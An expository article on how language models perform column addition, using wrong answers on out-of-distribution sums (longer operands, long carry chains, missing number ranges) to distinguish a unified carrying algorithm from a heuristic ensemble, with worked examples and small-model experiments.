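# Out-of-distribution arithmetic failures as evidence about internal algorithms

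## Column addition, inputs outside the training data, and two accounts of how models add

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody programs them to add, yet most can complete "147 + 255 =" without a calculator because the text they learn from contains sums. Their answers tend to become less reliable on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind that is absent from the training data or very rare in it. A sum might be OOD because its numbers are much longer than those in the training data or because its carries fall in an unusual way. Wrong answers on such sums may be evidence of the procedure the model used, much as a teacher can work out from a pupil's mistakes which step went wrong, but how much they reveal is an open question. A model that adds short numbers correctly might run one general procedure, perhaps imperfectly, or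 it might combine many narrow rules that cover the familiar cases and stop working elsewhere.

### Column addition

The two numbers in a sum are its operands. In the school method, a person writes one operand under the other, units below units and tens below tens, and works through the columns from right to left. The raw column sum is the sum of the two digits in a column, and the column sum also includes any carry from the right. If the column sum is 10 or more, the person writes down its last digit and carries a 1 to the next column.

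| 147 + 255 | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 7, 5 |
| Raw column sum | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Column sum | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Digit of the answer | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, use the same sum as an example and put the method into symbols. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. If $t_i$ is the raw column sum in column $i$ and $c_i$ the incoming carry, then

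$$T_i = t_i + c_i, \qquad s_i = T_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor T_i / 10 \rfloor,$$

where $T_i$ is the column sum, $s_i$ the digit of the answer, and $c_0 = 0$ because nothing arrives in the units column.

A column whose raw sum is 10 or more always produces a carry, and one whose raw sum is 8 or less never does. A column whose raw sum is 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. In the example above, the tens column has a raw sum of 9, so the carry from the units passes through it and changes the hundreds digit from 3 to 4. A carry chain is a run of neighbouring columns through which one carry travels.

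A close carry is a column whose sum, including the incoming carry, is exactly 9 or 10. An error of one in such a column flips the outgoing carry. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) put close carries at roughly 20% of the columns in random sums, which makes about 15 in a sum of two 75-digit numbers.

### How a transformer reads and writes a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of text handled as single units. Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. Some models use a separate token for each digit, so 147 becomes the tokens 1, 4 and 7. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and the early Llama models do this, while newer Llama versions have a separate token for every number of one, two or three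 digits.

When tokens hold several digits, a number can be split into groups from the left or from the right. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) give the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, so the operands become 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and the answer becomes 118|315|36. Because the answer has one more digit than the operands, its tokens cover different columns from theirs. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, forces grouping from the right, which lines up the columns. GPT-5 also groups from the left, and Bie and colleagues infer from token counts that Claude Opus 4.1 does too and that Gemini 2.5 uses single digits. These choices affect the errors models make, so a strange mistake may come from tokenization and have little to do with carrying.

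A transformer also needs to track each token's position. Its central operation, attention, combines information from different tokens but on its own ignores their order. As Li explains in *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), shuffling the input just shuffles the output in the same way. This would make arithmetic impossible, since 147 and 741 contain the same digits. Developers therefore add a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence.

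An absolute encoding gives every token a coordinate, such as "position 137". Learned absolute encodings store these coordinates in a table, and training adjusts only the entries for positions that occur in the training data. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes positions beyond that range as unconstrained, meaning that training does not determine what the model does there. A relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens. The widely used rotary encoding rotates each token's vectors by an angle that grows with its position, so that attention's comparison of two tokens depends on the distance between them. Some models have no explicit position encoding. *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation* (2025) cites earlier work in which transformers that process text strictly from left to right still picked up positional information.

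Relative encodings do not remove the problem of longer operands, because the distance between digits of the same place value grows with operand length. With single-digit tokens, these digits are four tokens apart in "147+255" and eleven apart when the operands have ten digits. A model that has only added short numbers has never had to match digits at that distance, whichever encoding it uses. Li makes the general point that being able to compute an encoding for a distant position does not guarantee that a model can use it reliably.

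A language model writes its answer one token at a time from left to right, while carries travel from right to left. To write the 4 of 402, a model that writes one digit per token must already have taken into account the units column, whose digit it writes last. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states the difference as two lemmas. Any algorithm that writes the highest digit first must have access to all digits of both operands from the first digit it writes, while one that writes the units first needs only the two digits in the current column and the incoming carry at each step.

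A model's lookahead is the number of columns to the right that it takes into account before it writes a digit. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit of the answer requires a lookahead of two. Writing the answer in reverse requires no lookahead, so Lee and colleagues, like many researchers after them, trained some models on sums such as 128 + 367 = 594, in which the operands keep their usual order but the answer, 495, is reversed. Reversal is a sensible way to find out whether a transformer can learn to carry at all. But it changes the task, so success with reversed answers is only indirect evidence about a commercial model that writes 495. A model that writes 402 as one token has a different problem, because it must produce all three digits in a single step.

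### Three ways for a sum to be out of distribution

*Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) defines OOD generalization as keeping average error on a different test distribution comparable to average error on the training distribution. It separates length generalization, where test inputs are longer than those in training, from value generalization, where test inputs are not longer but contain magnitudes that never occurred in training. For addition, it helps to treat carry patterns as a third case.

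Operands longer than any in training are the best-known kind of input outside the training data. Length generalization in addition means adding such operands correctly, for example computing ten-digit sums after training on sums of up to five digits. The rules of column addition stay the same, but there are more columns, and the positional encoding has to represent more positions and longer distances.

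Carry patterns can be rare even when every operand has a familiar length. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) give the example 55555 + 44445 = 100000, where a carry that starts in the units travels through all the other columns. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. If the digits are random, the chance that the units produce a carry and the next four columns all pass it on is $0.45 \times 0.1^4$, or about one sum in 22,000. Randomly sampled training and test sets therefore contain very few such sums. Some researchers deliberately include extra sums of this kind in the training data, as Quirke and colleagues did, and these sums are then no longer out of distribution for that model.

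Test inputs can also differ from the training data in range or notation. A training set might contain every three-digit number except those from 500 to 599, or it might contain only sums in ordinary decimal digits while the test uses letters for digits or a different base. The same addition procedure works for numbers in the missing range, but a different base requires a change to the procedure because columns carry at a different total.

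In practice the cases overlap. A longer operand is also a larger number, and a sum with more columns has more close carries and more room for long chains. If a model fails on 20-digit sums, the cause may be unfamiliar positions, the larger number of carries, or both. Separating these causes requires a test that varies one factor while holding the others fixed.

### When the label "out of distribution" is certain

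Whether an input is OOD depends on the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect for most commercial models. A pair of random 20-digit operands is almost certainly new to any model, since there are about $10^{40}$ such pairs. But OOD describes the kind of sum rather than the particular sum, and the training data may contain many 20-digit sums from web pages, spreadsheets or practice problems generated by the developer.

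*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts between training and test data, and calls a shift "assumed" when researchers suppose it exists but cannot check. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that when a model is trained in several stages, an input can be out of distribution for one stage and familiar from another. For example, a sum might be common in the web text from the first stage but missing from the later stage in which the model learns to follow instructions.

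The usual remedy is to train a small model from scratch on data that the researchers control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this outside arithmetic. Its test inputs contain spelling mistakes, and its model learned only from machine-written children's stories, which should contain almost none. Arithmetic allows stricter control, because a program can generate the training sums and record every one. The drawback is that a small network trained only on sums may add differently from a large one that learned arithmetic incidentally. For commercial models, calling an input "OOD" is best read as an informed guess that it was rare in the training data.

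### The unified algorithm and the heuristic ensemble

On the first account, a model that adds well has learned a unified algorithm, meaning one procedure that it applies in the same way to every digit column, whatever the operands. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) describes the familiar version as two tasks, adding the digits in the same position and carrying a one where necessary. This account is attractive partly because the procedure is compact. With 100 pairs of digits and two possible incoming carries, 200 cases cover every column of every sum, however long. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 would need a million entries and would not cover larger numbers.

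A unified algorithm can differ from the school method. The scheme of Quirke and colleagues first uses each column's raw sum to label it as a definite carry (10 or more), a possible carry (exactly 9) or no carry. A possible carry becomes definite if the column to its right carries. For 147 + 255, the units column is definite and the tens column is possible, so the tens column becomes definite too, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. This procedure finds the first digit before any other digit of the answer exists, which suits a network that writes from left to right. It counts as unified because every column goes through the same steps. It could still occasionally fail if the network performs a step unreliably.

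In the rival account, the model relies on a heuristic ensemble, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Before a model writes a token, it scores every candidate. Each heuristic responds to some pattern in the operands and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. One of the paper's examples responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. To illustrate with 147 + 255, one rule might raise the scores of even answers when both operands are odd, another the scores of answers near 400 when the operands are near 150 and 250, and a third the scores of answers ending in 2 when the operands end in 7 and 5. Each rule raises the score of 402 a little, and together they give it the highest total.

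This differs from memorizing sums because each rule covers many sums, including some that never occurred in training, so an ensemble of rules can answer new questions correctly. But no single rule performs addition, and the rules together may not cover inputs far from the training data. The account also fits how models learn, at least loosely, since training rewards whatever improves prediction on the training data, whether or not it holds elsewhere. It may apply more narrowly than its name suggests, because Nikankin and colleagues studied models that write a whole short answer as one token, and they acknowledge that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

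Several possibilities lie between the two accounts. A model could apply a general procedure with a limited reach. Baeumel and colleagues describe one that looks ahead a single column. The model estimates the incoming carry from the sum of the two digits in the next column to the right and ignores everything further right. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry is certain and the first digit is correct. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, and the model has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4. Baeumel and colleagues call this a heuristic, but in the terms used here it is a unified procedure with too short a lookahead, not a heuristic ensemble, because the same rule applies to every column.

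A model could also run a few partial procedures in parallel. For 147 + 255, one might estimate that the answer lies between 396 and 405, while another works out that the last digit is 2. Only 402 satisfies both. Each procedure may work on a wide range of inputs, although neither performs addition by itself. A network might also learn exact column addition separately for each of the first five columns. It would then appear to follow an algorithm on numbers of up to five digits, but not on longer ones. The two accounts are therefore better seen as ends of a range, along which models differ in how many separate rules they use and how widely each rule applies.

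### Why accuracy on familiar sums cannot separate them

Any of these mechanisms can score well on sums that resemble the training data, because training selects for that. Even a perfect score would not show which mechanism a model uses. The table with a million entries would answer every sum of numbers up to 999 correctly, but it contains no procedure for adding. Hupkes and colleagues observe that in language tasks generally, too, simple heuristics can produce high scores on test data sampled in the same way as the training data.

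The one-column lookahead shows that a high score can be weak evidence of how a model adds. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the lookahead should get the first digit of a two-operand sum right 97.4% of the time, since it fails only when the raw column sum is 9, one of 19 possible values, and then only half the time. Their calculation treats the 19 values as equally likely, but random digits sum to 9 in 10 cases out of 100, which lowers the figure to 95%. A complete carrying procedure that got one sum in twenty wrong would earn about the same score on random sums, and so could a good set of heuristics.

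Failure on unfamiliar sums is more informative, but it is also ambiguous. A model might handle digits and carries in a fully general way and still fail on long operands because it cannot locate the matching digits. For addition, then, failure outside the training conditions does not prove that a model did not learn the task as intended, although many generalization studies, as Hupkes and colleagues describe them, treat it as proof.

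The usual scoring rule, exact match, counts an answer as right only if every digit is right, so it treats all wrong answers alike. The correct answer to 147 + 255 is 402, and the answers 302 and 911 both score zero, even though 302 is what you get if you drop the carry into the hundreds column and 911 has no obvious connection to the sum.

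## Which wrong answers each account predicts

Researchers who studied children's arithmetic in the 1970s and 1980s could not observe the procedure a pupil used, so they tried to reconstruct it from the digits in the pupil's wrong answers. Their work is the closest precedent for drawing conclusions from a language model's mistakes, and it ran into difficulties that also arise with models.

### Inferring children's procedures from their errors

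*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his errors were random. For 2,975 + 1,828 he wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever two digits added up to 10 or more, he wrote the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit, so 5 + 8 = 13 and 9 + 8 = 17 both became 1. He carried nothing into the other two columns, where he wrote 9 and 3. The sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where he worked out 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote the 4.

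Another pupil in their examples carried correctly but never cleared the carry, so it accumulated from column to column. In 328 + 917, the pupil added the carry from the units to the hundreds as well as the tens, and got 1,345 instead of 1,245. A child who keeps track of carries on their fingers and forgets to fold the fingers back down would make the same mistake.

In 1978 Brown and Burton called such faults bugs, a term borrowed from programming. As VanLehn explains in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (1987), a bug is a small change to a correct procedure, such as a missing step, that reproduces a pupil's errors. Burton wrote a program called Debuggy that found 76 kinds of bugs in the subtraction work of thousands of pupils.

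The inference worked largely because the predictions were precise. In *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (1983), VanLehn gives the example of pupils who have trouble borrowing across a zero. If you know only that a pupil lacks this skill, you can predict that he will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. If you also know that he fails to change the zero to a 9, you can predict that he will answer 98 to the first problem instead of 188. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accepted a bug only if it generated the answers to an entire test, so a match was unlikely to be a coincidence. They also separated bugs from slips, which are unintended, careless errors such as 7 − 3 = 5 that experts make too.

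Many bugs appeared when researchers tested pupils on kinds of problem they had not yet met in class, which is fairly close to testing a model on out-of-distribution inputs. Some pupils always borrowed from the leftmost column, whichever column needed the ten, so they answered 166 instead of 256 for 365 − 109. VanLehn attributes this bug to textbooks that introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the leftmost column is also the next column to the left. Borrowing from either the leftmost column or the next column to the left gives correct answers on those problems, so pupils need to be tested on problems with at least three columns to show which rule they have learned.

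A third rule, "borrow from the tens column", fits the two-column examples equally well, but VanLehn knew of no pupil who had followed it. Brown and VanLehn called such procedures "star-bugs", meaning they are so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no pupil will use them. A good theory of bugs had to generate the bugs that pupils showed and no star-bugs. Researchers have much weaker grounds for ruling out a procedure as absurd for neural networks.

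The bugs were also less stable than the programming metaphor suggests. In one study that VanLehn cites, 49% of third graders had stable subtraction bugs, compared with 27% of fourth graders and 13% of fifth graders. Much of the decline reflects learning, since the share of pupils without bugs rose from 19% to 39% and then 60%. But about a third of the third and fourth graders, and about a quarter of the fifth graders, were neither free of bugs nor had stable ones. Pupils with a stable bug often showed it again two days later, and some still had it after six months.

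Other pupils switched between bugs within a single test, which the researchers called bug migration. One pupil first borrowed a ten without reducing any other column, then borrowed correctly on two problems, and later settled on taking the ten from the leftmost column. VanLehn argues that the pupil's underlying procedure stayed the same throughout but had a gap, and that the pupil improvised around it differently on different problems. Brown and VanLehn had predicted such switching before anyone had evidence of it, which counts in favour of their theory. Even so, diagnostic programs had been unable to diagnose about 50% of children, according to Orey and Burton's *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992).

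More than one procedure might reproduce a pupil's work exactly. VanLehn describes two ways to borrow across a row of zeros. In one, the pupil treats each zero as a new borrowing problem inside the current one. In the other, the pupil moves left, adding ten to every zero, and then moves right again, reducing each column by one. Both produce the same marks in the same order. VanLehn needed a separate hypothesis about how pupils learn from lessons to choose between them. He stressed that a bug is only a notation for errors, and that their explanation has to come from elsewhere.

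Researchers can test a language model more easily than a child in some ways, because they can give it thousands of sums and repeat any of them. But the psychologists started from the strong assumption that a pupil's procedure is a slightly damaged version of the one taught at school. A model that learned to add from finished sums was never taught the school method, and its procedure might not resemble it at all. It therefore makes sense to start with a wider set of candidate mechanisms and work out the wrong answers each would produce.

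### One sum worked through several mechanisms

In 2,746 + 1,254 = 4,000, the raw column sums, from the thousands to the units, are 3, 9, 9 and 10. A carry starts in the units and passes through the tens and hundreds into the thousands, so a mistake about any carry makes the answer wrong.

A right-to-left procedure that loses the carry out of the tens gives 3,900. It gets the units and tens right, but the hundreds column stays at 9 and has no carry to pass on, so the thousands digit stays at 3. Two digits are wrong, and the answer is off by 100. If the procedure loses the carry out of the units instead, the answer is 3,990, which has three wrong digits but is off by only 10.

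Now suppose that a model writes from left to right and misjudges only the carry into the thousands. It writes 3 and gets the remaining digits right, so its answer is 3,000. Only one digit is wrong this time, but the error is 1,000. A score that counts correct digits therefore ranks 3,000 above 3,990, while one based on numerical distance ranks it below. The answer 3,000 does not prove that the model worked from left to right, because a right-to-left procedure that loses the carry out of the hundreds gives the same answer.

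A one-column lookahead that treats a raw sum of 9 as "no carry" gives 3,900. For the thousands digit, the model checks the hundreds, finds a 9, adds no carry and writes 3. For the hundreds digit, it checks the tens, finds another 9 and writes 9. For the tens digit, it checks the units, finds a 10 and correctly writes 0. The right-to-left procedure that loses the carry out of the tens gives the same answer, though it works in the opposite direction and fails for a different reason.

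The three possible lost carries produce the same three wrong answers as the three lookaheads that are too short. With the same "no carry" default, a lookahead of zero columns gives 3,990, two gives 3,000, and three gives the correct 4,000.

Baeumel and colleagues define their version of the one-column lookahead slightly differently. For two operands, the estimated carry into column $i$ is

$$c_i^h \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}+1}{10} \right\rfloor \right\},$$

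where $t_{i-1}$ is the raw sum in the next column to the right, and the model picks one of the two values at random. The values are the same unless $t_{i-1}$ is 9, in which case they are 0 and 1. For 2,746 + 1,254, the model has to guess twice, once for the thousands and once for the hundreds. It arrives at 3,900, 3,000, 4,900 or the correct 4,000, each with a probability of one in four if the guesses are independent.

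The fixed default fails only when a carry arrives, and its wrong answers are always too low. Guessing can also produce answers that are too high, by adding a carry that does not exist. The two models with single-digit tokens that Baeumel and colleagues tested had trouble with a raw sum of 9 both with and without an incoming carry, which fits guessing better than the fixed default. A model that guesses "at random" might still make the same wrong guess every time it is given a particular sum, with its guesses varying only between different sums.

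The digits of the answer 4,900 are inconsistent, because the 4 is correct only if the hundreds column carried, and a hundreds column that ends in 9 cannot have carried. A right-to-left procedure whose only fault is losing carries never produces this answer. It suggests that the model estimated the carry separately for each digit, without accounting for the digit it had already written.

If the model adds each pair of digits correctly, mistakes about carries can lead to only eight answers to this sum. The units digit must be 0, the tens and hundreds digits must each be 9 or 0, and the thousands digit must be 3 or 4. Any other answer requires another kind of error.

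A model that combines an exact last digit with a rough estimate of size could easily give an answer outside this set. It computes a last digit of 0 and estimates a total close to 4,000, so it might write 3,990 or 4,010. A carry mistake cannot produce 4,010, since the tens digit can only be 9 or 0. But ignoring every carry also gives 3,990, so a researcher who saw only that answer could not tell a rough estimate from a failure to carry. Over many sums, the same model should make both kinds of error, which is one reason to look at a whole set of errors, as Brown and VanLehn did.

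The last two mechanisms produce larger errors. A model that ignores the thousands digits adds 746 and 254 and answers 1,000. This could happen if it had learned to add three columns separately and had never learned a fourth. A one-place misalignment turns 2,746 into 27,460 and gives 28,714. If the other operand shifts instead, the sum becomes 2,746 + 12,540 = 15,286. All the carrying in these answers is correct, so an exact-match score of zero would understate the model's ability to carry.

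Two more addition problems distinguish most of these mechanisms. The first changes 2,746 to 2,743, which removes every carry but keeps the two raw sums of 9. The second, 2,346 + 1,271, has no raw sum of 9 and only one carry, from the tens column, where the raw sum is 11.

| Mechanism | 2,746 + 1,254 = 4,000 | 2,743 + 1,254 = 3,997 | 2,346 + 1,271 = 3,617 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to left, loses the carry out of the tens | 3,900 | correct | 3,517 |
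| Left to right, misses any carry into the thousands | 3,000 | correct | correct |
| One-column lookahead, treats 9 as no carry | 3,900 | correct | correct |
| One-column lookahead, guesses at 9 | 3,000, 3,900, 4,900 or correct | 3,097, 4,097, 4,997 or correct | correct |
| Exact last digit with a rough size | 3,990 or 4,010 | 3,987 or 4,007 | 3,607 or 3,627 |
| Blind to the thousands | 1,000 | 997 | 617 |
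| First operand one place too far left | 28,714 | 28,684 | 24,731 |

How much researchers can learn from such answers also depends on how they sort them. Bie and colleagues compare a wrong answer with the correct one from left to right and stop at the first wrong digit. They count a close-carry error if that digit is one too small and the column to its right sums to 10, or if the digit is one too large and that column sums to 9. By this rule 3,990, 3,900 and 3,000 are all close-carry errors, because each starts with a 3 instead of a 4 and the hundreds column sums to 10. The category therefore includes lost carries, short lookaheads and some rough estimates.

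Their rule for misalignment errors is stricter. At least the first six digits of the answer must match the sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places. They chose six digits because a random answer would match only about 0.002% of the time. This is sensible for long sums, but the rule would exclude 28,714 because it has only five digits.

### The assumptions behind each prediction

The claim that a model has learned a unified algorithm does not by itself predict any of these wrong answers. A unified algorithm that works perfectly gives 4,000 here and the correct answer to every other sum. Predicting an error requires an assumption about what goes wrong, and different assumptions lead to very different errors.

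One possible assumption is noise. The model follows the right procedure but occasionally makes a mistake on a step. If it gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, then Bie and colleagues' formula for the chance of a correct answer is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

where $n$ is the number of close carries. The chance that the first mistake falls on the $j$-th close carry is $p(1-p)^{j-1}$. To give a sense of scale, suppose that $p$ is 1%. A random 20-digit sum has about four close carries, and the model gets about 96% of such sums right. For 75-digit sums, with about 15 close carries, the figure is about 86%. The decline is gradual, and nothing special happens at the longest length in the training data.

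Noise would plausibly cause more carry errors when a column sum is close to 10. A network that represents column sums slightly imprecisely might confuse 9 with 10, but it is unlikely to confuse 14 with 9. This prediction assumes that the noise is in the column sum. A procedure that forgets carries at random would be as likely to lose the carry from a column that sums to 14 as from one that sums to 10.

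Another possibility is limited depth. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, the processing steps it applies in order before writing each token. If a model passed a carry along by one column per layer, it would run out of layers on a long enough chain. It would then be reliable on chains up to some limit and unreliable beyond it, even when the operands have a familiar length. The short lookaheads in the worked sum have the same effect. But a network could combine information from several columns in one layer, so we can't predict the limit from the number of layers alone.

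The added assumption might also concern position. If the model cannot match up the digits of operands longer than any in training, accuracy should drop sharply beyond the training lengths, with large misalignment errors. Tokenization would affect the size of the misalignment. A model with three-digit tokens might easily misalign an operand by a whole token, or three places.

The heuristic ensemble account also needs added assumptions. If the ensemble's rules covered every possible sum, it would make no errors either. If it may contain any rule at all, the account fits any set of mistakes, because we can suppose a rule that caused each one. The account is testable only if we assume that the rules reflect the training data, with many rules where training sums were common and few or none elsewhere.

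### Predictions for other kinds of sum

Under these assumptions, the mechanisms predict that different features of a sum should matter. "No effect" in the table means no effect when the other features stay the same.

| Mechanism | Longer operands | Longer carry chains | Particular digit pairs | Operand order | Number range | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column procedure that loses carries at random | Gradual decline | More carries to lose | Matter only through carries | No effect | No effect | A power of ten for each lost carry |
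| Column procedure with a short lookahead | Gradual decline | Reliable up to a limit | Pairs that add up to 9 cause errors | No effect | No effect | Usually a power of ten; combinations if it guesses |
| Column procedure that misaligns the operands | Sharp drop beyond training lengths | No effect | No effect | May decide which operand shifts | No effect | Very large |
| Exact last digit with a rough size | Decline as the estimate gets coarser | No effect | Only the last pair needs exact treatment | No effect | Worse for larger numbers | A multiple of ten, in either direction |
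| Blind to the thousands | Fails above three digits | No effect | No effect | No effect | Fails from 1,000 upwards | The value of the missing digits |
| Heuristic ensemble | Sharp drop where the rules run out | Worse if chains were rare in training | Patchy, even among similar sums | Can matter | Drops in ranges missing from training | Varied, often with some features of the right answer |
| Do the two main accounts disagree? | Very little | Very little | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

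The last row compares a unified algorithm, in any of its imperfect forms, with a heuristic ensemble. The two accounts make nearly the same predictions about length, even though longer operands are the most obvious test. A gradual decline in accuracy fits noise well and a sharp drop fits a positional failure, but an ensemble can produce either, depending on how the number of applicable rules falls with length, so quite different mechanisms can have matching accuracy curves.

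Both accounts also predict failure on long carry chains. A short lookahead would fail because the carry comes from too far away, and an ensemble would fail because long chains were rare in training. If the training data contains many long chains, however, an ensemble should improve on the kinds of chain it was trained on. A model with a fixed limit on its lookahead should still fail beyond that limit, although the extra training might also extend it.

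A better test compares problems that have the same column sums but different digit pairs. For example, 1,638 + 2,362 and 2,746 + 1,254 both equal 4,000, and both have raw column sums of 3, 9, 9 and 10. A column procedure that works from these sums should make the same kinds of error at the same rate on both problems. An ensemble might have a rule that fits one problem and not the other, so its errors could differ. A large set of matched pairs would show whether the differences are greater than chance.

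A unified algorithm could have one badly learned digit fact, so uneven difficulty across digit pairs does not show which account is right. It is more informative to test whether a pair is hard in every column. Suppose a model often gets 7 + 8 wrong. If the error appears wherever a column adds 7 and 8, in the units as well as the hundreds, the model may be applying one procedure with a single faulty entry. If it appears only in the hundreds, or only when the operands are close to a particular size, narrow rules are the more natural explanation.

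Operand order can also help distinguish the two accounts. A procedure that adds digits column by column gives the same answer in either order. A heuristic might respond to a pattern in the first operand but not in the second, so 2,746 + 1,254 and 1,254 + 2,746 could receive different answers. But a unified algorithm can also produce an order effect if it misaligns the operands. For example, if a model tends to shift the first operand one place to the left, reversing the order changes its wrong answer from 28,714 to 15,286. An order effect therefore supports the ensemble account only after the researcher has excluded misalignment errors.

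For number range, the clearest test is to leave a gap in the training data. A unified algorithm should handle the missing operands if training still includes many examples of each digit in each column. Leaving out scattered numbers such as 547 and 682 meets this condition. Leaving out every operand from 500 to 599 is a harder test, because with three-digit operands, the model never sees a 5 in the hundreds column during training. A model that shares one procedure across columns could still apply what it learned about 5 in the tens and units, while a model that learned each column separately could not. Either test works best with single-digit tokens. If 547 is one token and never occurs in training, the model may have no way to determine which digits it contains, and it could fail however general its method of adding is.

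Error size mainly helps distinguish mechanisms that fall between the two accounts. If a rough estimate is precise to a fixed percentage, its range of possible answers widens as the numbers grow. At 1% precision, the last digit is still enough to identify 402, but an answer near 4,000 could lie anywhere from 3,960 to 4,040, and nine numbers in that range end in 0. The model should then make errors of 10, 20, 30 and 40 in both directions, even on sums without carries. Lost carries instead produce answers that are too low by 10, 100 or 1,000, and only on sums that require a carry. A few hundred wrong answers might be enough to distinguish these patterns, even if the models had the same accuracy.

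## Small models trained on a fully known set of sums

When researchers know every sum a small model was trained on, they can work out which procedures answer all of them correctly. Usually more than one procedure does, and the model's wrong answers on other sums can show which one it resembles.

### Columns that never varied in training

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained small transformers on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. Their main addition model had three layers, used a separate token for each digit, and wrote the digits of its answers in reverse order. They padded every operand to five digits with zeros, so 349 + 705 became 00349 and 00705, followed by the reversed answer 450100. The model got almost every new three-digit sum right but got every longer one wrong.

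The wrong answers followed a rule. For 1,349 + 2,705 the model answered 1,054, which is the sum of 349 and 705. Xu and colleagues compared its answers with the formula

$$\hat f(a,b) = (a \bmod 1000) + (b \bmod 1000),$$

where $a \bmod 1000$ is the number formed by the last three digits of $a$. The two agreed on all 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000. Changing the thousands digit of an operand hardly affected the probabilities that the model gave to each digit of the answer. This is the "blind to the thousands" mechanism from the worked example, which answers 1,000 to 2,746 + 1,254.

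Training could not have ruled out this procedure. The thousands digit was 0 in every training operand, so correct addition and addition of the last three digits gave the same answer to every training sum. Similarly, the pupils who borrowed from the leftmost column had a rule that worked on every two-column problem in the textbook.

The padding also rules out some explanations for the failure. Since every operand occupies five places, a longer number doesn't lengthen the input or change the distance between matching digits. Every position had appeared in training. The only new thing about 01349 is a 1 in a place that had always held a 0.

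Two variants confirm that the failure does not require longer sums. In one, every training operand had 0 as its units digit, and in the other, every training operand had 0 as its tens digit. Both models got all the familiar kinds of sum right and all the others wrong, and both ignored the digit that had never varied. The first model would treat 147 + 255 as 140 + 250 and answer 390, while the second would treat it as 107 + 205 and answer 312. Models trained to write answers in the usual order showed the same truncation as those trained to write them in reverse, but took about 7.4 times as long to train. Larger models and larger training sets didn't help either. As training went on, their answers to longer sums matched the formula more and more closely.

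The result is quite different if a column varies in training but lacks one digit. Lee and colleagues removed the digit 5 from a single column of their three-digit training sums, then tested the models, which wrote reversed answers, on sums with a 5 in that column. Accuracy was 66% when the missing 5 was in the units, 94% in the tens and 85% in the hundreds. If a model had learned a separate table of digit facts for each column, it would have had no entry for these cases. Lee and colleagues think that the models inferred from the other columns how a 5 behaves. The models may also represent digits in order and so be able to place a 5 between 4 and 6. When the training sums instead left out 500 randomly chosen numbers entirely, the reversed-answer model got 100% of the sums containing them right.

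A model can still add in a column it has learned to use, even if one digit never appeared there during training. But if the column held only zeros, training does not reward the model for using it.

### Why division by 100 generalizes and division by 101 does not

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, developed a theory of this behaviour for models with absolute position encodings. Suppose that the longest training operands have $n$ digits. In the first $n$ columns from the right, the model meets every pair of digits, with and without a carry, so it can learn to write the correct digit. The next column of the answer contains only the final carry, so in training it is always 0 or 1. All columns further left contain 0. The model therefore learns

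$$\hat f(a,b) = (a \bmod 10^n) + (b \bmod 10^n),$$

which is too small by at least $10^n$ whenever an operand has more than $n$ digits.

The theorems are informal and assume unlimited training. The argument also doesn't explain why a model should ignore an unfamiliar digit in an operand. A 2 in a place that had always held a 0 might just as well disrupt the other columns. The main support for this step is experimental. Models trained on sums whose longer operand had four digits got 0% of sums with five to nine digits right, and 100% of their answers matched the formula. The theory also predicts that addition can extend to longer operands with relative position encodings, because the rule for each column then depends on distances between digits.

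Shorter sums can fail too if the training data have large enough gaps. Suppose both leading digits in every training sum are 6 or more. The leading column then always produces a carry, so every training answer begins with a 1. According to the theory, the model will also put a 1 in that place when it adds shorter numbers.

A stricter test of the theory uses modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $p$, called the modulus. Earlier experiments had left it unclear why models that learned this task with a modulus of 100 could do it for much longer operands, while models that learned it with a modulus of 101 could not.

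The theory explains the difference even if both models read their operands in the same way. For example, 11,234 + 15,678 = 26,912, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 100 and 46 when divided by 101. A model trained on four-digit operands ignores the leading digits and computes 1,234 + 5,678 = 6,912, which leaves remainders of 12 and 44. This sum is 20,000 too small, and because 20,000 is a multiple of 100 but not of 101, only the second remainder is wrong.

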